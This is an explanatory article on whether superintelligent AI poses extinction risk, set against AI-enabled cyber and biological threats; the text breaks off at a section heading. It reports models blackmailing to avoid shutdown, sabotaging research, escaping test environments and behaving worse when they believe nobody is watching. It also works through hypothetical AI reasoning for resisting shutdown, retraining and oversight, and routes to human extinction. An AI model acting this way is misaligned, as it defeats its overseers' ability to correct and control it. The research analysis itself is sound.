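# Extinction risk from artificial superintelligence, compared with AI-enabled cyber and biological threats

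## What superintelligence, extinction risk and catastrophic risk mean

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical AI system that substantially surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive work, including science, strategy and persuasion. Some researchers, legislators and company leaders believe such a system could escape human control and cause human extinction, and they consider this the gravest security threat. Others would rather focus policy on dangers that are nearer and easier to document, chiefly people using AI to carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Both groups use "catastrophic", often for very different outcomes.

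### Systems, and the ways they do harm

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs at about human level across nearly all cognitive work. An employer could assign it bookkeeping one day and contract law the next, and get roughly what a competent professional would deliver. A superintelligence would do the same range of work far better than the best people in each field. It might design a vaccine, plan the factory and persuade a reluctant government to fund it, all better than any human team could. A system that is superhuman in only one area doesn't qualify. AlphaZero, a program from Google, taught itself the board game Go in 2017 and surpassed human players within hours, but it was far from superintelligent because it could only play board games.

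A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can do many different tasks, such as writing code, translating a letter and answering a medical question. OpenAI's Astra was a frontier model in September 2026, and it will stop being one when newer models surpass it.

Misuse means deliberately using an AI system to do harm. For example, a gang might have a chatbot write ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and then attack a hospital with it. The gang is at fault, since the chatbot works as the gang intends. How much the chatbot matters depends on its uplift, which is how much it adds to what the gang could do with other available tools. If the gang can buy equally good ransomware on a criminal forum, the uplift is close to zero.

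Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot, because nothing in its training had distinguished getting the coin from going there. Misalignment can also arise from the reward used in training. In another experiment in the report, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but didn't improve the answers. Nobody intended harm in either experiment, and neither system did much harm. How dangerous a misaligned system is depends on what it can do.

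Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot correct or stop them. For example, an AI agent might copy its software onto rented servers in several countries and keep running after its developer shuts down the original, with nobody able to trace all the copies. In the summer of 2026, within about a week of each other, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had escaped their test settings and got into real computer systems, according to ABC11's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Neither company wanted this, but both could still pause some of their tests and add monitoring, so these episodes were not loss of control in the strict sense, which requires both conditions.

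Sources disagree somewhat about exactly what counts as loss of control. Bengio and colleagues use the term when regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such events, bases its whole scheme on the difference between these two cases, since recovery is still possible in the first. Bengio and colleagues also recognise a passive form, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any AI breaking out.

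These terms classify dangers by cause, as do Bengio and colleagues, who put cyberattacks and biological weapons under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and slower social effects such as lost jobs under systemic risks. A hacking gang and a runaway superintelligence therefore fall into different categories. But the categories don't indicate severity, so a malfunction could be anything from a chatbot's wrong answer to human extinction.

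### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

A second set of words grades the outcome, whatever caused it. Three invented cases show where the boundaries lie.

A pandemic that killed 1 percent of humanity, roughly 80 million people, would be a global catastrophe, meaning serious harm on a worldwide scale from which humanity could recover. The 1918 influenza is some evidence that humanity would recover, since it killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the world's population and civilisation carried on.

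If the pandemic killed everyone, that would be extinction. If a few thousand people survived on remote islands, the species would not be extinct, however bleak their future looked.

In the last case nobody dies, but AI systems hold all real power, including over armies, courts and the economy, and people can never take it back. This is an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both extinction and any other permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The pandemic that kills everyone is therefore existential too. If people won back power from the AI systems after thirty years, the episode would count as a global catastrophe instead, because the loss would not be permanent. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* also distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of control, which can instead lead to outcomes ranging from dystopia to the "complete marginalization of humanity".

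Calling an outcome existential involves a value judgement. Someone who expects the machines to rule wisely might deny that humanity has lost anything drastic. Writers on the subject still commonly count lasting disempowerment as existential, and one good reason is that people could no longer correct a mistake. Some authors treat existential catastrophes as the worst kind of "global catastrophe", which would make all three cases global catastrophes. It is more useful to reserve that term for harm that humanity could recover from, because the most important difference is whether recovery is possible.

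Extinction risk is the chance that every human dies, and existential risk and global catastrophic risk are the chances of the other two outcomes. When analysts discuss the size of a risk, they usually mean more than its chance. Bengio and colleagues, for example, define risk as the combination of the probability and severity of a harm. Two people can therefore agree on what might happen and still disagree about which risk is larger.

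Published probabilities often don't separate these categories. In 2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers how likely it was that advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe outcome. The typical answer was 5 percent, as Nolan (2026) recounts in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Rewording the question to ask specifically about humans losing control of advanced AI doubled the typical answer to 10 percent, even though loss of control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more likely than all the ways combined. Neither figure is a probability of extinction alone, because "similarly severe" includes outcomes in which everyone survives but AI systems hold power.

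### The idea from 1965 to 2026

Novelists imagined machines taking over in the nineteenth century, but the modern argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at all intellectual activities. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that makes the next systems more capable and each round speeds up the next. Good thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he found it curious that so few people outside science fiction raised this point. Nothing in his argument for the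 machine's enormous ability implies that it would be docile.

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people whenever its goals conflicted with theirs, and might hide its aims until nobody could stop it. This conclusion depends on several premises about what goals such a system would have and how far people could shape them. Bostrom also wrote that a superintelligence might help reduce the existential risk from other technologies, including synthetic biology, so building it first could conceivably lower the total risk. That would help only if the superintelligence's goals were compatible with humanity's.

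On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk. It urges the world to make reducing the danger of AI-caused extinction a priority "alongside other societal-scale risks", and gives nuclear war and pandemics as examples. The signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and more than 100 professors of AI, among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential figures in the field.

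The short statement could attract many signatories partly because it leaves so much open. It specifies an outcome, extinction, but no mechanism, so people who feared a runaway superintelligence and people who feared an AI-designed plague could both sign it. Its comparisons are also loose, since every pandemic in recorded history has been at worst a global catastrophe, which is less severe than extinction. The word "alongside" avoids ranking the risks. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, also resisted ranking them, listing cyberattacks and weaponisation as urgent risks too and describing the matter as "yes/and" rather than "either/or". Critics did not accept that attention could be shared so easily. Human Rights Watch was among those who wanted scientists to work on the known harms of AI instead of speculative future ones, and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru objected that some of the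 people raising the alarm had invested billions in the companies building the technology.

The argument reached a mass audience on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in a series of posts on X. Coxon, who had spent about three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that his complaint was narrower than the headlines. Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure on them, not that it was fake, and he thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

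People still working in the industry agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. These are different claims, although news coverage treated them as one. Hubinger's warning is about extinction, while Christiano's would also come true if everyone survived but nobody could take power back from AI systems. Hubinger's figure is also a personal judgement, so it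 is better evidence of what informed people believe than of how likely extinction is.

People also rejected the warning for different reasons. A senior Pentagon official dismissed it as a "doom loop", according to Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks, but that extinction by 2030 is not among them and the constant focus on it has made things worse. President Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", and his adviser David Sacks blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", as Basu (2026) describes in *I am the Hoax Buster*. Trump also argued that a slowdown would squander America's lead over China. Recent legislative efforts had aimed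 to suspend AI progress until federal oversight existed, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). Although Marcus and Trump are both sceptics, Marcus disputes a forecast and wants attention on other harms, while Trump's argument about China concerns what the US would lose by slowing down, which has no bearing on whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

### One danger or three

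Coxon warned of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". People already use AI to commit hacking crimes, and in Coxon's warning an uncontrolled system would also hack for its own ends. Similarly, terrorists could use an engineered virus as a weapon, and a hostile superintelligence might use one, among other means, to kill people. Are AI-enabled hacking, AI-enabled biological attack and runaway superintelligence degrees of one danger or different kinds of danger? Which of them should governments build policy around?

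If extinction risk from superintelligence differs only in degree from AI-enabled cyber and biological threats, governments can begin with the crimes they can observe, and much of what they learn will help them prevent extinction. If it differs in kind, a country could stop every hacker and bioterrorist and still face a system that nobody can switch off. Conversely, halting all work on superintelligence would leave existing models available to anyone who wants to misuse them.

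## The argument that a superintelligent AI would escape human control

The fullest statement of the argument comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that has studied the problem for two decades. Its 2025 essay *The Problem* presents the argument for general readers. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, made the same case that year in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title they mean literally. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent unless governments soon intervene aggressively.

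The argument has four premises:

1. AI capability will not stop at the human level.
2. Superintelligent systems will pursue goals persistently.
3. Those goals will probably differ from the ones their developers intended.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will resist correction, and it will succeed.

If all four premises are true, people permanently lose control to a machine. Whether they would also die depends on what it could do in the physical world. A critic needs to refute only one premise to defeat the argument, and critics disagree about which is the weakest.

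### Capability beyond the human level

MIRI first points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. A developer can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips, whereas the width of the birth canal limited how large human brains could grow. Evolution also never optimised those brains for science or mental arithmetic, so there is little reason to think the best human scientists are near the maximum possible ability. MIRI expects AI to quickly surpass people in the abilities it still lacks, as it did in Go, and recursive self-improvement to speed up progress.

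Few critics think human ability is an upper limit for AI. More of them object that superintelligence is too distant to plan for, which was easier to defend two years ago. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, tracks progress with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. If that pace continued, the horizon would reach a full working year, about 2,000 hours, in a little under two years.

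AI has advanced even faster in mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson discussed OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about which tasks computers can solve even approximately. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. These results make it hard to argue that current methods will stall below the level of the best human experts, at least in mathematics.

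But mathematics may be a special case. A computer can check a proof automatically, so developers can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. This is harder where success is vague or takes years to confirm. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Models did worse on the newer METR tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They are improving even on tasks like these. METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

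A superintelligence would need good judgement as well as mathematical skill. How soon AI acquires that judgement may depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data for the assessment, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the main result was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work probably accounted for most of the gain.

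Faster progress doesn't have to lead to an intelligence explosion. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into stages. More capable models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces more capable models. The doubling at Anthropic shows that a shortage of computing power for experiments has not yet cancelled out the extra labour. Davidson thinks the shortage still might do so later, in which case AI could completely automate AI research without causing an intelligence explosion.

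MIRI's argument about speed is weaker. Its essay *The Problem* claims that as soon as AI can do something at all, or very soon afterwards, it vastly outperforms any human. Critics on LessWrong, an online forum, replied that this is false for chess, essay writing and computer programming, among other tasks. Chess programs took decades to go from playing their first full games to beating the world champion in 1997. One defender of the essay conceded that the passage was hyperbole but defended its main point, that people wrongly assume skilled humans are near the top of the possible range of ability. One critic agreed about the range but still thought the speed mattered a great deal, estimating that a three-year period of roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely.

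### Why a capable system would pursue goals

MIRI uses "pursuing a goal" to mean continually changing the world in ways that bring about a particular outcome, which doesn't require feelings or desires. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about winning, but when an opponent blocks its plan, it keeps playing to win and finds another. MIRI argues that any long project requires the same persistence and ability to find new plans. If a company asks an AI to build a railway over five years, suppliers will fail and regulators will object, and the AI won't finish the railway unless it keeps finding ways around such problems. AI Impacts, the research group behind the 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, adds that companies have commercial reasons to build goal-directed systems and that training might produce them even when nobody intends it.

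Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written about advanced technology since the 1980s, offered an alternative in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He described a large collection of AI services, each of which would be superhuman at a bounded job, such as designing a bridge or checking a contract, and would stop when the job was done. People could get most of the benefits of superintelligence this way without building any single agent that pursues long-term goals.

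MIRI replies that companies are trying to build agents that take on whole projects with little supervision. The 27-hour tasks show that this is working, but they only partly support the premise. An agent that works persistently on a piece of software for a day and then stops has no obvious reason to care what happens afterwards. MIRI's conclusion requires goals that last longer, either because the task itself takes years or because the system carries some aim from one task to the next. Longer tasks are coming because customers want them, but there is much less evidence that models carry aims of their own between tasks.

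### How the goals could turn out wrong

Bostrom (2012) argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, which he called the *orthogonality thesis*. On this view, a sufficiently intelligent being would not have to be wise or kind, though people often assume it would be. Intelligence, in this argument, is skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, and the goal itself is separate from that skill. For example, a chess program examines millions of positions and scores each one by how good it is for its own side. If a programmer reverses the scores, the program will search just as well as before, but for the quickest way to lose.

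Some philosophers object that anyone who fully understood morality would be moved to act on it, so a superintelligence would become good by thinking hard enough. But a skilled con artist can understand trust without wanting to deserve it, and a machine might understand human ethics in the same detached way. Even if a superintelligence could have almost any goal, as the orthogonality thesis holds, this shows only that one with terrible goals is possible, as is a benevolent one. To show that terrible goals are probable, MIRI needs an argument about how developers make these systems.

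The argument starts from the claim that developers grow AI models instead of designing them. A training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs score well, and nobody can reliably read the model's goals from those numbers. Developers may score the wrong thing, which is a failure of *outer alignment*. Cold Takes' *Why would AI aim to defeat humanity* gives the example of human raters whose own mistakes sometimes lead them to penalise accurate answers and reward ones that fool them. Developers may also score the right thing but get a model with a different goal that happened to earn the same score, which is a failure of *inner alignment*. The agent that ran to the coin's old location is a small example. MIRI's favourite example is evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led people to nutritious food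 until people could make junk food.

Until recently, people had to argue mostly by analogy about whether a superintelligent AI's goals would be wrong. Experiments now test parts of this question, and the results are mixed.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to fix a known failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which sometimes did seriously harmful things in fictional scenarios, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers retrained one of these models, Claude Sonnet 4, on different material and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios involving blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Before retraining, the average rate was 22 percent. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations lowered it only to 15 percent. When the examples also had the AI explain its ethical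 reasons, the rate dropped to about 3 percent, and a larger set of such examples lowered it to about 1 percent.

Another set of examples, in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice, worked just as well with a twenty-eighth as much text. Training on giving advice thus improved the model's behaviour in a very different situation, where it acted alone under pressure. In a separate experiment, documents about Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should act) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In further experiments, the improvements from the constitution documents survived later rounds of training. These results are evidence against MIRI's description of alignment training as hammering on surface behaviour.

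In the same research, Anthropic found that training a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, directly on scenarios resembling the test cut its blackmail rate almost to zero. Anyone who looked only at the test would have thought the problem was solved, but in unfamiliar situations the model still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents. Developers could use this to shape a model's values, but it also means that alignment training alone doesn't determine them. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that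 efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

All of these measurements also assume that a model behaves in tests as it would elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test is weak evidence of how it will behave otherwise. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives some evidence that such suspicion affects behavior. He describes an experiment in which the company's researchers altered a model internally so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, and it then behaved worse.

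A model that suspects it is being tested isn't necessarily hiding anything. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested four models as research assistants in a simulated AI company and found no confirmed attempts to sabotage safety research, although two of the models could distinguish tests from real use when asked to. Such suspicion also doesn't excuse bad behaviour. After a model attacked real people's systems during a test in July 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing its targets were simulated.

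For current models, then, training shapes behaviour more deeply than MIRI's analogies suggest, and the claim that the goals will *probably* be wrong looks too strong. There is much less evidence for a superintelligence. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that aligning superintelligent models remains an unsolved problem, and that their tests can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose catastrophic action.

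### Why a system would resist correction

Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals will want many of the same things as means to those goals. In *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares compare such agents to drivers, nearly all of whom need to stop for fuel, whatever their destination.

Suppose a hospital network trains an AI to cut waiting times, and the AI ends up with the goal of making the waiting time in the database as low as possible. If it is much more capable than the staff, its reasoning might go like this:

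1. If the staff switch it off, the recorded waiting time will rise, so it has a reason to stay on.
2. If they retrain it to care about patients, it will stop working to lower the number. By the standard of its current goal that is a loss, so it has a reason to prevent retraining.
3. With more computers, money and authority over admissions, it could push the number lower and protect it from disruption. It therefore has a reason to acquire all of these.
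4. The staff would interfere if they understood its plans, which gives it a reason to seem cooperative until they can't.

Each step also applies if the AI's goal is to prove theorems or make trains run on time, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares think they can predict a superintelligence's behaviour without knowing its ultimate goal. The danger they see in the hospital AI is its indifference to the patients, not hatred of them.

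Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who led research at Meta for many years, thinks this argument attributes human psychology to machines. In a 2019 article in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. Humans have one because they evolved as social animals competing for status and mates. Machines have no such history, so LeCun and Zador think they would seek power only if someone built that drive into them.

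Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered LeCun with the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. Even with no desire for power, the robot has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it's off. As a made-up example, suppose the robot succeeds 99 percent of the time if it stays on, but there is a 10 percent chance that someone switches it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of success is 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 percent. If it disables the switch, which takes some effort, its chance is 97 percent, about 8 percentage points higher.

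LeCun responds that engineers would add guardrails. In the example, they could penalize the robot by more than those 8 points for touching the switch, and it would leave the switch alone. That would work, but developers can't write a penalty directly into the goals of a current model. They can only train the model and hope it learns one. LeCun wants to replace today's models with designs in which engineers specify the objectives themselves. That might solve the problem, but it wouldn't apply to a superintelligence that companies build with current methods.

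Amodei takes the danger more seriously than LeCun but denies that it is inevitable, "or even probable, from first principles". He thinks the pessimists have mistaken "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for a proof, and that they assume an AI will single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Anthropic's research instead suggests that models absorb many humanlike motivations, or "personas", from the text they are first trained on, and that later training mostly selects among these. A model can also learn *how* to carry out a task, so it needn't choose its methods solely by whether they would achieve the goal.

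He still thinks things could go badly wrong, often in strange ways. A model that has read many stories about AI rebellions might expect AIs to rebel. Another might conclude that humanity deserves to die because of how it treats animals, or that the model itself is playing a video game where it must defeat everyone else. He thinks it is enough cause for concern that some such behaviour is plausible and that a powerful system could carry it out coherently.

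Yudkowsky replies that a superintelligence that wants paperclips, staples and a hundred other things has as much use for resources as one that wants only paperclips. Other critics expect the psychological complexity of current models to fade as they become more capable, much as an expert's quirks matter less once the expert knows the best move. Amodei can answer that this prediction, too, rests on theory, and that AI systems have repeatedly surprised the theorists. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review of the arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) also treat dangerous power-seeking as following only under certain assumptions.

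The blackmail experiments partly fit both accounts. Models that chose blackmail often reasoned, like the coffee robot, that being decommissioned would prevent them from serving their assigned goal. But in the research sabotage scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, even though a name has no bearing on which plan best achieves a goal. Kutasov and colleagues think the model was treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acting as AIs do in fiction. This supports Amodei's account of the cause and suggests that better training could help. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether it would still help with a system far better at planning.

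### Whether resistance would succeed

MIRI asks readers to imagine a superintelligence as, at minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. Each would do about two hundred years of thinking every week. MIRI expects them to defeat humanity because they would have better technology, just as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century.

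Faster thinking wouldn't speed up every part of science, though, because cells take time to grow and factories take time to build. MIRI accepts that such delays would keep technology from advancing ten thousand times faster, but it expects a fast-thinking AI to plan so carefully that it needs few tests, as the designers of space probes do. It's hard to know how much testing careful planning could replace, because space probe designers can rely on well-understood physics, while much of biology and nearly all of politics is less predictable. But an AI wouldn't need to advance technology ten thousand times faster to win. Amodei, who rejects much of MIRI's argument, agrees that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to.

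People might also use some AI systems to keep others in check, much as police and rival powers usually contain people who want to take over a society. Amodei doubts that this would be enough, because companies train their models in similar ways and the same flaw could appear in all of them at once. Some technologies also favour the attacker, so a few misaligned systems could do great damage even if there were many good ones.

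The hardest dispute is over what developers can learn before a system is strong enough to take over. MIRI argues that they must get alignment right on the "first critical try". While a system is too weak to take over, people can observe its failures and correct them, but once it is strong enough, they may be unable to correct a failure. In the LessWrong discussion, a defender of MIRI's view compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However much the owner learns from the baby dragon, those lessons have to work on the adult the first time, whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow.

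The critic answered that people constantly rely on what works in one setting to work in another. A machine that works in America, for example, usually works in Australia. The critic argued that to show alignment will probably fail at the critical moment, MIRI would need to explain what changes then and why that would break methods that had worked before. Paul Christiano, in an earlier exchange with Yudkowsky, agreed that developers have to get the critical try right but argued that they can still learn useful things from earlier experiments and failures.

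MIRI's defender tried to identify the changes. For instance, the systems become smarter than humanity as a whole and gain options they never had in training. If two dozen things change at the threshold, careful developers might see early signs of twelve and anticipate another six, which leaves six they have never tested. These numbers are illustrative, and perhaps none of those six would matter. But the critic accepts that one change is especially worrying: a model that is working against its developers may behave well only because it can't yet win, in which case its good record is no evidence of safety. The strength of MIRI's case therefore depends heavily on whether models become deceptive before they become powerful, and whether developers would notice.

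### Multiplying the steps

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to quantify this argument in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming all the earlier ones had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can feasibly build AI that plans, understands its situation and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 65% | 65% |
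| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

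Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05, or about 5 percent. This is a probability of existential catastrophe, not of extinction. In 2022 Carlsmith added that his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

Soares went through the same six steps in a response to the report and arrived at more than 75 percent. He and Yudkowsky also object to the method. Multiplying the probabilities is mathematically correct as long as each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but people find it hard to make that assumption fully. Someone estimating the fifth step has to imagine a world in which misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, and may instead picture today's world with one thing changed. People also hesitate to call any step nearly certain, and the effect of this caution compounds. If the right figure for each of six steps is 10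 percent higher than the one a person writes down, the product is little more than half of what it should be. A list of steps also describes only one path, so it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

Those are good reasons to be suspicious of the 5 percent, but estimating each step separately is still useful. Without separate steps, a vivid story can seem likely even though it requires many things to happen, and two people who disagree can't tell where they disagree. The method can also be used to test MIRI's own confidence. If its four premises are all necessary, a total above 90 percent requires an average of more than 97 percent for each, given the ones before it. MIRI would reply that many paths lead to the same disaster, so blocking one doesn't help much. That reply is strongest for the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would win, because it could try several plans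 and only one has to work. The reply is weaker for the claim that the AI's goals will be wrong in the first place, where 97 percent is hard to reconcile with the results of alignment training.

Carlsmith's table also shows how much the events of 2026 should change the estimated risk. Those events bear most directly on whether people can build such systems and whether they have reason to, and both now look close to certain. Setting those two steps to 100 percent raises his original total from 5 to about 10 percent. Setting the difficulty of alignment to 100 percent as well raises it to about 25 percent. A much higher estimate requires believing that misaligned systems would very probably seek power on a large scale and that people would very probably fail to stop them.

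## Whether an AI outside human control could kill everyone

Even if MIRI is right about control, and nobody can switch off the computers running a misaligned superintelligence, the AI might fail to kill everyone or might never try. MIRI expects everyone to die in this situation, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why nobody would survive somewhere and adapt. Evidence that AI could start a terrible war, or that it can prove famous theorems, doesn't show this.

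### From mass death to extinction

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A disaster that killed 99 percent of them would leave 82 million, roughly the population of Germany. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, imagines a disease that kills 99.99 percent in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* More than 800,000 people would survive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. Even a death rate of 99.9999 percent would leave about 8,200 people.

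Those last people would also be the hardest to reach. A disaster kills the most exposed people first, so the survivors increasingly live on remote islands, in polar stations or in places that closed their borders in time. Isolation can protect people from even a very lethal disease. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa kept ships away and nobody there died of influenza, while in neighbouring Western Samoa the disease killed about a fifth of the population.

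Survival after such a disaster wouldn't be secure. If one person in 10,000 survived, a city of a million would have about a hundred inhabitants, with no working hospital or power station. Vermeer and his colleagues accept that such a small population would be much more vulnerable to the next catastrophe. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, adds that some past cataclysms on Earth might have wiped out humans if they had happened now. It therefore treats human extinction as possible, though seemingly unlikely. Humanity's large numbers and wide dispersal make extinction much harder to cause than mass death, but they don't rule it out.

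### RAND's three routes

In RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025), Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon tried to refute the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they didn't count the collapse of civilisation as extinction. They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate, three dangers that people often call existential.

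They found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer writes, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably leave survivors. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports that the team also thought strict safeguards "at present" prevent AI from causing any use of nuclear weapons. This second finding is more likely to change, because a government could bring AI into its decisions about nuclear weapons, or an AI could gain unauthorised access to the systems involved.

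The team couldn't determine whether pathogens could cause human extinction. They thought engineered diseases could probably approach 100 percent lethality and spread around the world quickly, but some communities would isolate themselves, and an AI would have to find and kill them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as saying "we cannot rule out the possibility". Vermeer's article is a little stronger and calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. In the report's scenario, people, not an autonomous AI, oversee and carry out the attack.

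The climate route came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Warming from carbon dioxide wouldn't kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. But Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of far more powerful greenhouse gases, less than the world's yearly output of plastic, would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They also found it unclear what AI would contribute. To use this method, an AI would have to direct chemical production on an industrial scale and hide it from international monitoring.

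Vermeer concludes that killing everyone would be very hard for an AI but not impossible. That is a fair summary, but it understates the evidence against the team's hypothesis. The team rejected one route, left another open and found that the third is physically sufficient. They considered the routes separately for most of the analysis but acknowledged that a capable attacker might combine them, in which case no single method would have to reach everyone.

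### What the AI would need

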